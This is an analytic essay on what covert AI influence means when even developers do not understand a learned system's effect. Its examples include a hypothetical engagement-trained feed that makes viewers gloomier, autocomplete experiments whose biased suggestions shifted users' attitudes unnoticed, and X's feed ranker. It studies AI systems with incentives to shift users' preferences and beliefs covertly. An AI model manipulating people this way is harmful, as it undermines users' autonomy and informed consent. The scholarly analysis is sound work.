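# What "full awareness" means when neither users nor developers know how an AI system influences people

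## Covert influence and systems that learn

People usually resent manipulation when they discover it, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it from ordinary persuasion. One common answer is that manipulation is covert, meaning that the person affected is unaware of the influence or of how it works. This answer is still used for AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, says that manipulation often operates covertly and that the most dangerous kinds are those whose targets do not fully realise how or why their judgment is shifting.

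This answer assumes a human manipulator who knows the trick and hides it from the target. That assumption can fail for software that learns from data. Such software may change what people believe or feel in a way that its own developers do not understand, in which case nobody has the knowledge that the target lacks.

### Recommenders and learned policies

A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, such as videos, posts or suggested purchases. Developers usually train it to predict or increase engagement, which they measure with data such as clicks and watch time.

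Training starts from a training objective, a quantity that the developers want to maximise or minimise. They choose a model with many adjustable numbers, run it on records of past behaviour or on live users, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust those numbers to improve the objective. Repeating this produces a learned policy, the rule by which the trained system chooses its outputs. The developers wrote the objective and the procedure that produced this rule, but nobody wrote the rule itself.

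Suppose a video company's engineers train the ranking model for its feed only to increase minutes watched. People do watch for longer, but the feed also makes them slightly gloomier about the economy. The objective includes nothing about the economy or anyone's mood. The engineers know exactly what the objective is, but they do not know what in the ranking causes the gloom. It could be the choice of topics, the order, the pacing, or some combination that nobody has a name for.

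The gloom example is hypothetical, but effects of that general type are real. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

### Incentive and intention

Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentives from intentions. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. An intention requires more, so the evening feed could have an incentive to make its viewers gloomy without intending to.

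Causal influence diagrams make the idea of an incentive more precise. A diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant variables in the world, and the quantity that training optimises, with arrows for causal effects. There is an incentive to control a variable when a path leads from the decisions through that variable to the optimised quantity. For example, if gloomy viewers keep watching for longer, a path runs from the ranking to gloom and from gloom to minutes watched, so the training setup contains an incentive to make people gloomy. If certain videos instead hold attention for an unrelated reason and also happen to depress people, one arrow runs from the ranking to minutes watched and a separate one to gloom. There is then no incentive of this kind, even though viewers end up just as gloomy.

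*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal definition for the case of preferences. Let $\xi^{\theta}$ be the sequence of reward functions a person has over time, a reward function being a formal stand-in for what the person wants at a given moment. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi_{noop}$ the policy of doing nothing. The policy influences the person if

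$$P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

and an objective creates an incentive to influence if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it. Gloom about the economy is a belief or a mood rather than a preference, so the definition would need widening to cover the feed, but the comparison with inaction carries over. Whether the person notices anything plays no part in it.

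A system that optimises over a long horizon can gain from changing people now if the change brings more reward later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that such systems have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Short-horizon training is not a complete safeguard. Carroll and colleagues point out that developers also retrain and retune their systems, and that this outer loop might favour behaviour that is rewarded in the long run, even if each round of training optimises only for the next click.

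A system may have an incentive but not exploit it because it lacks the data, training or capacity. Carroll and colleagues therefore say a system has "intent" only if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They add that they are not making a claim about machine minds, and that designers remain as responsible as before. One of the criteria they review, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A ranking model that predicts minutes from viewing histories contains nothing obvious that would count as foreseeing gloom. So the evening feed may well have an incentive but probably has no intent, though nobody has settled how to measure intent in a trained model.

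The engineers intended longer viewing, but their system also had effects they did not intend. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a simpler case. A web designer who wants only a "good" page lets software test two variants on live visitors and automatically install the winner, which may be an exploitative design that no one had in mind.

### Persuasion, coercion and hidden influence

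*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential account of manipulation as covert. It starts from two open forms of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuasion here means offering a person reasons to evaluate, while coercion means constraining their options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. The two are close to moral opposites, but someone who faces an argument or a threat usually knows it.

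Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. The second condition excludes influences that a person misses only through inattention, such as a large sign over a discount shelf that a shopper never looks at.

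Deception is a special case on this view, since planting a false belief is one way to steer someone without their noticing. Other ways include playing on guilt or desire and framing true information to exploit a known bias. Susser and colleagues hold that a well-meaning manipulator who gets his target to eat better and exercise still harms him, by hiding from him why he acts as he does. They want to protect autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for reasons they recognise and endorse.

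In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk calls the account's central claim the "covertness thesis" and rejects it because a guilt trip can manipulate someone openly. Some definitions of manipulation don't require covertness. For example, Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, bases his definition on respect for a person's capacity for reflective choice.

Learned systems raise another difficulty, because Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent. No one intends the gloom that the evening feed produces, so their definition, read strictly, would class the effect as hidden influence but not as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also requires intent, since it defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does not, on the practical ground that developers want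 to know when manipulative behaviour occurs, whether or not anything intended it. That seems the better policy for systems whose rules come from optimisation, though it makes the definition rely more on covertness to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

### Covertness as one axis of four

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes for defining manipulation, but do not offer a definition themselves. The axes are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Including any one of them causes problems, and so does leaving it out. A definition without intent, for example, would count a system as manipulative if it did something covert and harmful only once, while trying out random actions during training.

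Harm is a harder axis to assess than it first appears. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. Applying this test requires a baseline, which is hard to set because people change even when no recommender is present. It also requires a judgment about what counts as better off. For example, if a feed makes a viewer gloomier about the economy, and the economy really is in poor shape, the viewer's beliefs may have become more accurate.

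They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is "attempting to change" what that person does, believes or prefers. A viewer who knows that a feed affects people may therefore still be largely unaware of how it does so. The word "attempting" also reintroduces something like intent, so the definition is hard to apply to an effect like the gloom, which perhaps nothing is attempting to cause.

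Susser and colleagues also use awareness to sort the neighbouring concepts of persuasion and coercion. In their account, a person who is aware of an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This distinction is rough. A commuter who is irritated by a billboard, knows what it is for and wishes it gone has not assented, but has not been coerced in Susser and colleagues' sense either, because no one has narrowed the commuter's options. The distinction still shows why awareness matters so much in this literature, since a person who does not know about an influence can neither consent to it nor resist it.

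The simplest way to find out whether an influence is covert is to ask people whether they are aware of what the system does. Carroll and colleagues see two problems with this method. The question itself may prompt people to say yes. People may also be mistaken about how the system operates, with nobody to correct them, because even the designers do not fully understand black-box models, which may adopt "manipulative strategies that the designers do not understand". Carroll and colleagues mention this only in passing, as a problem of measurement, but it is also a problem for the concept of covert influence, because we usually judge a person's ignorance against what somebody else knows.

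### The counterfactual-disapproval test

Unawareness alone is too broad a criterion. A tutoring program that learns what order to set mathematics exercises in changes what pupils believe by a method they know nothing about, and most of them would be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues use such a program as an example of influence that a person could meaningfully consent to. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) similarly argues that users in many situations consent to a recommender changing their preferences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) concludes more generally that using hidden influence as the only criterion produces false positives.

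A natural repair is to consider what the person would think of the influence if they knew. An influence is then covert, in the sense that matters, if the person is unaware of it and would disapprove if fully aware of it. Write $I$ for the influence, $p$ for the person, and $K$ for whatever $p$ would have to know in order to count as fully aware. Then

$$\text{Covert}(I,p) \iff \neg\,\text{Aware}_p(K)\ \wedge\ \big(\text{Aware}_p(K)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ \text{Disapprove}_p(I)\big)$$

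The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". The formula therefore means that $p$ is not aware of $K$, and would disapprove of $I$ if $p$ were. The tutoring program is not covert by this test, because the pupil would approve. An open threat is not covert either, however much the victim hates it, because the victim already knows about it. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree.

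The test in this exact form is a reconstruction, though its parts have a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports two forerunners. Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what one may presume they want. His test also has two parts, but it appeals to what people want as they are, not what they would want if better informed. In 2005, Alan Strudler used a counterfactual, proposing that manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect only because the person is unaware of the chain. His counterfactual concerns whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it, while the disapproval test concerns whether the person would mind. The answers can differ, since a viewer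 might learn all about the evening feed, object strongly, and still grow gloomier.

Susser and colleagues write that people who learn that someone has manipulated them "feel played", and the test uses that reaction as its criterion. For them, autonomy requires that a person could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them, even if the person never does.

Some of its details are unsettled, including whether $p$ is the viewer before or after a winter of evening videos. This matters because an influence may change the standards by which a person would judge it. The later viewer, now gloomy, may think the gloom is realistic and see nothing to disapprove of.

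The larger gap is $K$. "Fully aware" is not a definite condition until somebody specifies what the person must be aware of. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, lists two separate failures under secrecy: a person may not be fully aware of the intent to influence, or of the means. Carroll and colleagues mention ignorance of a system's decision procedure, of its training process, and even of the fact that it is operating, and find it unclear which, if any, should be essential.

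Whether the influence counts as covert depends on the choice of $K$. If $K$ is the fact that a program picks the evening's videos to keep people watching, many viewers already know it, and the influence is not covert for them. If $K$ is the fact that the feed makes its viewers gloomier about the economy, viewers do not know it, and a good number would presumably object if they did. If $K$ is an account of what in the ranking produces the gloom, viewers do not know that either, but the test requires them to imagine learning something that the engineers could not tell them.

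## What a person could be aware of

The knowledge that full awareness requires, $K$, could include at least six kinds of fact about the evening feed. A viewer can know any one of them without knowing the next.

### Six objects of awareness

*Operation* is the fact that a learned system chooses what the person sees. A viewer who thinks an editor chose what is in the feed, or that the feed lists the latest uploads, does not know this.

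The *aim* is the quantity the developers trained the system to increase. For the feed, this is minutes watched. A viewer can know that software picks the videos and still assume the company trained it to find the day's most important stories.

*Outputs* here means the features of what the system shows without which the person would not have changed. Suppose the gloom comes from the feed's tendency to end the evening with stories about layoffs. A viewer who knows all about minutes watched can watch every one of these videos without realizing that when they appear matters.

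The *route* is the psychological process by which those features change the person. If a magazine reported that feeds ending with a story about layoffs make people gloomy, its readers would know the outputs but not the route. The last story of the evening might stick in memory, vivid cases might make layoffs seem more common than they are, or people might just sleep badly afterwards. The outputs and the route together make up the influence mechanism, the causal path from what a system shows someone to a change in that person.

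The *effect* is the difference between what this particular person believes or feels with the system and what she would have believed or felt without it. A psychologist who lectures on the power of vivid examples may watch the feed and never notice that her own expectations have fallen. She may also notice but attribute the change to the weather. Knowing the effect therefore requires knowing both that one has changed and that the feed caused it.

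The *origin* is how training produced a policy that chooses these outputs. A viewer who correctly traces his gloom to the feed may not know whether training rewarded the gloom or only produced it as a by-product.

People don't have to become aware of these things in the order listed. For example, someone can notice the gloom before learning that any software is involved, and an engineer can know roughly what the origin is without knowing anything about the route.

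### How existing accounts divide these facts

Most accounts use fewer categories. *SHAPE* distinguishes secrecy of intent from secrecy of means. Its example of secret intent is a deepfake video designed to swing public opinion. Viewers would find the video less credible if they knew its purpose. Its example of secret means is a recommender whose user knows that the algorithm exists to maximise time on the platform, but not how it does so. Its methods may include occasional recommendations that grow more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory over time.

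The evening feed doesn't fit this scheme well. Secrecy of intent requires someone who intends the influence, and nobody intends the gloom. A viewer who knows that the company wants her to spend more time on the feed already knows the only intent involved. She still lacks some knowledge of the means, but she also doesn't know the feed's effect on her or the origin of its policy, and the scheme has no separate heading for these.

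In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk asks what must stay hidden if manipulation is hidden influence. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the influence was generated. If it is the last, any influence produced by generative AI without a label saying so would count as manipulative. Klenk's examples of open manipulation include a case from Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and the buyers are fully aware that the agent is manipulating them. These buyers know what the agent wants and notice the smell, and they probably know how it is meant to affect them, but they could still have no idea how much it added to their offer.

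Carroll and colleagues could not say which kinds of ignorance are essential to covertness, and they doubt that one answer would suit every context. They suggest using how poorly people understand the way the system works as a proxy. Some research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, measures understanding by whether people get better at predicting what a model will do. This would miss a lot as a measure of covertness, because a viewer could learn to predict tomorrow's line-up accurately without knowing how months of such line-ups had affected her.

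In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argue that people should be able to learn three separate things: that someone is influencing them, how the technique works, and how it affects their beliefs, values and decisions. They define a technique as subliminal if it is likely to leave people unaware of at least one of these. One of their examples is advertising matched to personality. A shopper may recognise an advert as an attempt at influence, and even notice that it is working, without knowing that the advertiser chose the wording to suit her predicted personality. Because the definition is so broad, they rely on further conditions, such as distorted behaviour and likely harm, to identify the cases that need action.

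The debate about nudges offers a finer division. Nudges are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fact, using the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. The environmental fact is that the food is at eye level. The effect fact is that its position might influence what a diner chooses. The nudger fact is that someone put it there, knowing this, in order to influence diners. The feed has environmental facts and effect facts about gloom, but no nudger fact. An effect fact is also more general than the effect defined above, because it concerns what an arrangement can do to people. A diner may accept that the food's position can influence people while believing that it did not influence her.

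The accounts line up with the six objects roughly as follows.

| Object | What each account calls it |
|---|---|
| Operation | The fact that a system is operating (Carroll and colleagues) |
| Aim | Intent (*SHAPE*); intended outcome (Klenk); the influence attempt (Bermúdez and colleagues); nudger fact (De Marco and Douglas) |
| Outputs | Means (*SHAPE*); decision procedure (Carroll and colleagues); environmental fact (De Marco and Douglas) |
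| Route | Means (*SHAPE*); psychological mechanism (Klenk); how the influence works (Bermúdez and colleagues) |
| Effect | Effects on decisions, values and beliefs (Bermúdez and colleagues); effect fact, in general form (De Marco and Douglas) |
| Origin | Training process (Carroll and colleagues); how the influence was generated (Klenk) |

### Asking people and testing them

Even when we have settled what a person should be aware of, we can decide whether they are aware of it in more than one way. Psychologists have argued about this for over a century in research on subliminal stimuli, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two standard measures. A stimulus is below the *subjective threshold* if the person reports no perception of it. It is below the *objective threshold* if the person, when forced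 to choose, cannot tell it from other stimuli better than chance. Researchers express the second measure as $d'$, an index of how well someone tells stimuli apart, which is zero for pure guessing.

People's reports of awareness do not always match their performance. In a nineteenth-century experiment by Peirce and Jastrow, people compared pressures on a finger and did better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. They may have perceived the difference unconsciously, or they may have been slightly aware of it but needed a stronger impression before they would report it. If the second explanation is right, any $d'$ above zero is evidence of awareness, and reports of seeing or feeling nothing are unreliable. Jimenez and colleagues do not think the matter is settled. Some experiments find that people begin to report awareness at the same point where they begin to do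 better than chance, and some psychologists doubt that unconscious perception exists at all.

Bermúdez and colleagues use "objective threshold" differently, to mean the intensity at which a stimulus begins to affect behaviour. In this sense, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect a person but too weak to notice. They describe a study in which drivers received information about energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested that people drove more economically, including those who said they had felt nothing. But Bermúdez and colleagues report that subliminal effects in general are weak and very brief, if they exist.

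Viewers of the evening feed see every video in full, so neither threshold applies to it directly, but the difference between asking and testing still matters. Suppose a viewer says she has no idea what makes the feed depressing. An experimenter could show her pairs of line-ups and have her guess which of the two leaves people gloomier. If she guessed well, she would know the outputs as measured by the test, but not by her own account. The counterfactual-disapproval test uses the word "aware" twice without specifying the sense, and a strict and a lenient reading would give different answers about who is already aware.

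### Knowing the technique and spotting each use

Telling people in general terms that a technique is in use may not help them notice it. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to see. Most people would object, and probably still would if the government announced the policy in advance. Yet many of the same people accept a cafeteria that puts the healthy snacks first.

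Bovens explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. The announcement provides type interference transparency, because people know that the government uses techniques of this kind. It does not provide token interference transparency, the ability to recognise each use. Diners can see how the food on the counter is arranged, but viewers would need special equipment to notice the carrots.

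Bovens requires only that a watchful person could in principle identify the intention behind the arrangement and blow the whistle if necessary. He does not ask for a billboard beside the counter to explain it, because such techniques work best when people don't notice them, and the billboard would weaken them. Other writers set stronger or weaker requirements. De Marco and Douglas find four in this literature: that the nudger be willing or able to defend the nudge publicly, that the nudger actually disclose it, that the person could easily become aware of it, and that the person is in fact aware of it. A company could meet either of the first two and leave every viewer as ignorant as before, for instance by publishing its methods where no viewer reads them.

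A line in the app saying "we order videos to keep you watching" would give the evening feed type transparency. Token transparency is much harder to provide. The viewer sees tonight's line-up but not the others the system could have shown her, and a single evening that ends on layoffs looks unremarkable. If the effect builds up over months, watching carefully might not reveal it on any particular evening. Bovens's watchful person also looks for an intention, but no one intended the gloom. In this respect the feed is closer to the spliced carrots than to the cafeteria, although the viewer can see everything in it.

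### How well people know what influenced them

Viewers may not be able to discover the influence by examining their own reactions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic review, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. According to the review, people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that mattered, of their own response, or that the stimulus affected the response.

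Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the best-known experiment. Passers-by judged items of clothing laid out from left to right, and chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict, even though the researchers had randomised the positions. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have affected them and gave other reasons. They could see the layout but did not know that it had influenced their choice.

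*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports about the causes of their thoughts and choices, but not their reports of what they were currently attending to or feeling. By that standard, a viewer who says she feels gloomy about the economy is probably right, but her explanation of why deserves less confidence.

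Critics have also questioned what the clothing experiment shows about causes. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that in the version with stockings, a pair's position may have made it look brighter. A shopper who said she chose it for its brightness would then have given her real reason, even though it was not the brightest pair. Another shopper might have heard the question as a request to justify her choice, and so not tried to explain what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

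There is direct evidence that people do better on some tasks. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* studied choices between options that differ in several attributes. The researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight that person gave each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had expected people to know substantially less about their own weights.

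These results rule out the blanket claim that people have no idea why they choose as they do, but they are less reassuring about the feed. The studies used controlled settings in which people reported on attributes of the options in front of them, and nobody gives a viewer a list of the features of a line-up that might matter. *Testing the construct validity* notes that mistakes about causes are especially likely when the cause is subtle, surprising or distant in time. As a cause, the order of last month's videos would be subtle and distant, and it would surprise most viewers.

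### Biased autocomplete

Recent experiments with writing assistants tested several kinds of awareness. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants wrote a short essay on a contested issue. Some of them had an AI model suggesting how their sentences might continue, and the researchers had instructed the model to favour one side.

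*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, about 24 words at a time, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

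People who had written with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided group, on a scale from one to five. The assistant also moved people more than the fixed list did, which suggests that the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift and that writing alongside the suggestions adds to it. Roughly 30 percent of participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This result is less secure because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may have differed from the rest to begin with.

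The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured attitudes weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not change.

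Few participants seem to have noticed. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also said the assistant had not influenced their thinking. Some of them may have been right, since we can't tell from an average shift of half a point whose views changed.

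In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was surprised the advance warning failed, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

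Of the six objects, the warning covered the assistant's aim, or at least the fact that it had a slant. It did not cover the route. The researchers knew the aim and origin of the bias exactly because they had planted it, but they could not have described the route either. Williams-Ceci lists three possible explanations. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the arguments on that side easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these.

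The experiments show that people can miss a slant and a change in themselves when both exist. Because the slant was planted, the experiments don't show whether commercial assistants have a similar one, or whether an effect nobody designed would be as large. The models are also several generations old now, and the experiments measured attitudes only in the short term.

### Awareness, resistance and approval

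The autocomplete experiments support distinguishing between knowing about a bias, knowing that one has changed, and resisting the change. A participant who had read the warning knew about the bias, or at least could have known, and her attitude could still shift. A warning provides less than full awareness, since someone may read that the assistant is biased and then find each suggestion fair.

People can also resist an influence without being aware of it. De Marco and Douglas describe Jacob, who works for a company whose chief executive has secretly had expensive, unhealthy snacks placed at eye level in the cafeteria. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he cares about his physique, so he looks for something healthier and buys it, with no idea that the placement might influence anyone. De Marco and Douglas say that he has resisted the nudge easily. Liliana's case avoids the objection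 that Jacob felt no pull and so had nothing to resist. She is tempted, reminds herself of her diet and walks on, equally unaware of the scheme. A viewer who switches off at ten every night on principle may similarly resist the feed's pull on her time.

In other cases knowledge does help. Bovens retells an old example in which people add an expensive radio when they buy a new car, but would never pay that price for the same radio the next day. Once someone points this out, they typically try to make their choices consistent, and the inconsistency is simple enough to correct on the spot. A person whose view of fracking moved by half a point while she was writing an essay has no comparable way to correct the change.

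None of this shows whether people would disapprove of the influence. The survey in the autocomplete experiments measured what participants thought about fracking or the death penalty, and a person's score could shift after a warning whether she resented the influence, welcomed it or did not care. The result is more relevant to Strudler's counterfactual about whether an influence would still work on someone who knew about it. In these experiments, the influence appears to have worked even on people who knew about the bias. But Strudler's proposal refers to knowledge of the whole chain of events, and nobody could test that until someone had worked out the chain.

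## How developers come not to know what their system does to people

Developers are best placed to work out how their system influences people, because they can read the code, run experiments on live users and examine the trained model. Outsiders can usually do none of these things. Developers may still not know, for reasons that differ from case to case.

### Opacity and its sources

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check by hand.

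On this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person, and it may stop being opaque to someone who learns more. Opacity also depends on the question, because different elements of the process are relevant to different questions. An engineer who wants to know why the evening feed loads slowly can ignore most of what matters to someone asking why it makes people gloomy.

It is therefore not obvious that a learned ranking model is essentially opaque. If every multiplication behind one evening's line-up is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to all of us, because no engineer could follow so many. But a short, true summary might be enough, such as "it tends to end the evening on alarming news". Engineers who lack that summary could learn it, perhaps from experiments or interpretability methods.

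Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the training to read code. And learned models combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that even an expert with full access may be unable to explain a particular output.

Secrecy and lack of training mostly affect outsiders, while the scale of learned models affects developers too. Developers can face the first two as well, since teams in a large company may not see each other's data, and engineers who read code fluently may have no training in recognising a change in someone's mood. Burrell's list also covers only the algorithm. Influence depends on how people respond as well, so an engineer who understood every step of the ranking would still have to find out how the line-ups affect viewers.

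### Four kinds of developer ignorance

Developers are *ignorant of the strategy* if they do not know what pattern of outputs training has produced. The evening feed's engineers would be ignorant of the strategy if they did not know that the feed tends to end with stories about layoffs.

Developers are *ignorant of the effect* if they do not know that the system changes people. An engineer might know all about the layoff stories and never suspect that viewers feel worse afterwards.

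Developers are *ignorant of the cause* if they have measured a change but cannot say what produces it. A survey might show that a feed makes people gloomier without showing whether the cause is the topics, the order or the pacing.

Finally, developers may have *failed to look*. Ordinary effort would have given them the knowledge, but nobody ran the survey or wrote the test.

When developers don't know the system's strategy, its effect or the cause, the result can be shared ignorance, where neither users nor developers know the influence mechanism. A failure to look is different because the developer could easily have found out, and we can still compare what viewers don't know with what a routine survey would have found. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. A company that has never surveyed its viewers doesn't know whether the effect would have been hard to detect, so it has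 little basis for claiming that nobody could have known.

### Whether failing to look is an excuse

Philosophers discuss this question under the name of culpable ignorance. Holly Smith's 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance* opens with a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, having failed to read the journal that would have warned against this. The doctor means well and does not know about the danger, but should have known. Few would say that the doctor did nothing wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether such a person is to blame for the injury or only for the earlier failure to read.

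Carroll and colleagues also do not excuse designers for what their systems learn. They cite Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, as long as they intend some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. On this view, a company that increases minutes watched and never asks how its feed does so could be manipulating its viewers, even though nobody there planned to.

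No company can test for every effect of a feed, because it could affect people in indefinitely many ways. It would be harsh to blame the evening feed's engineers for not asking viewers about the national economy in the first month. But not having looked is no excuse if developers had reason to suspect an effect and could easily have checked for it, and it looks worse if they preferred not to find out. Carroll and colleagues point out that outside researchers struggle to monitor deployed recommenders without the owners' permission, which owners rarely give because the findings might hurt their reputation.

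### X's feed code

In January 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. X's documentation (2026) says the company has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define, such as whether a post contains a picture or how many followers its author has. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the ranker Twitter published in 2023 used hundreds of such features.

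The new ranker, called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted it from a model called Grok-1. Its input is a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, which include liking the post, replying to it and reporting it. The system then computes

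$$\text{Score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is positive for actions such as likes and negative for actions such as blocking the author. After some further adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores appear first.

PPC Land (2026) reports that when X released its "open source" algorithm in January, it withheld the values of the weights, the trained model's parameters, the training data and the advertising code. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to include the advertising code. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The company had published the weights in 2023, and they showed that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets.

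The ranking principle changed less than some descriptions suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute analyzed the 2023 formula and found that it already put weights on predicted probabilities. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, therefore overstated the change when he told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual likes and shares, while the new one uses predictions. The larger change was that engineers no longer decide which properties of a post the ranker takes as inputs.

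Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, finds the new code for X's algorithm less revealing than the old. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he says that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the new system, any such bias would be inside the trained model. For example, if populist posts attracted more replies because they made people angry, a model trained to predict replies would learn to favour those posts without anyone writing a rule to do so.

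Wiedemann's account of the old code needs qualification. The 2023 code did contain labels for Musk, Republicans and Democrats, but Fortune (2023) reports that comments in the code described the party labels as "used purely for metrics collection". NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that Twitter fed its metrics about Musk into its experimentation platform, which had, at least historically, helped the company decide whether to release a change. The labels may therefore have affected the feed indirectly, but this is not evidence that the ranking formula boosted anyone.

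His comparison still holds in one respect. Anyone reading the 2023 code could find the labels and ask what they were for, whereas the new code shows the design of a transformer, which would look the same whatever the model had learned about Republicans. But the code isn't enough to confirm his further claim that the model has learned to exploit anger, because that depends on parameters that X had not published.

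X has since released much more. In May 2026 it added advertising code and a small, two-layer pre-trained version of Phoenix. On 13 August it added the working weights, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that people outside the company can now run some of the systems, including the ranker.

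A made-up example shows how far the weights get us. Suppose that a like has a weight of 1 and copying the link a weight of 40, and ignore all other actions. The model predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like post A and a 0.5 percent chance that she will copy its link. For post B, the figures are 20 percent and 0.1 percent. Then

$$\text{Score}(A) = 0.10 + 40 \times 0.005 = 0.30, \qquad \text{Score}(B) = 0.20 + 40 \times 0.001 = 0.24$$

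so A ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Anyone who knows the weights and the predictions can check this arithmetic, but it does not tell us what it was about post A that led the model to predict 0.5 percent. In terms of the six objects of awareness, the weights make the system's aim public and leave open which features of the outputs matter.

The engineers can tell from the design that some strategies are impossible. Phoenix scores each candidate post without access to the other candidates, so it cannot learn to place a story about layoffs directly after a cheerful one. But it does have the user's history, so it could learn that someone who has just replied to one alarming post is likely to reply to another.

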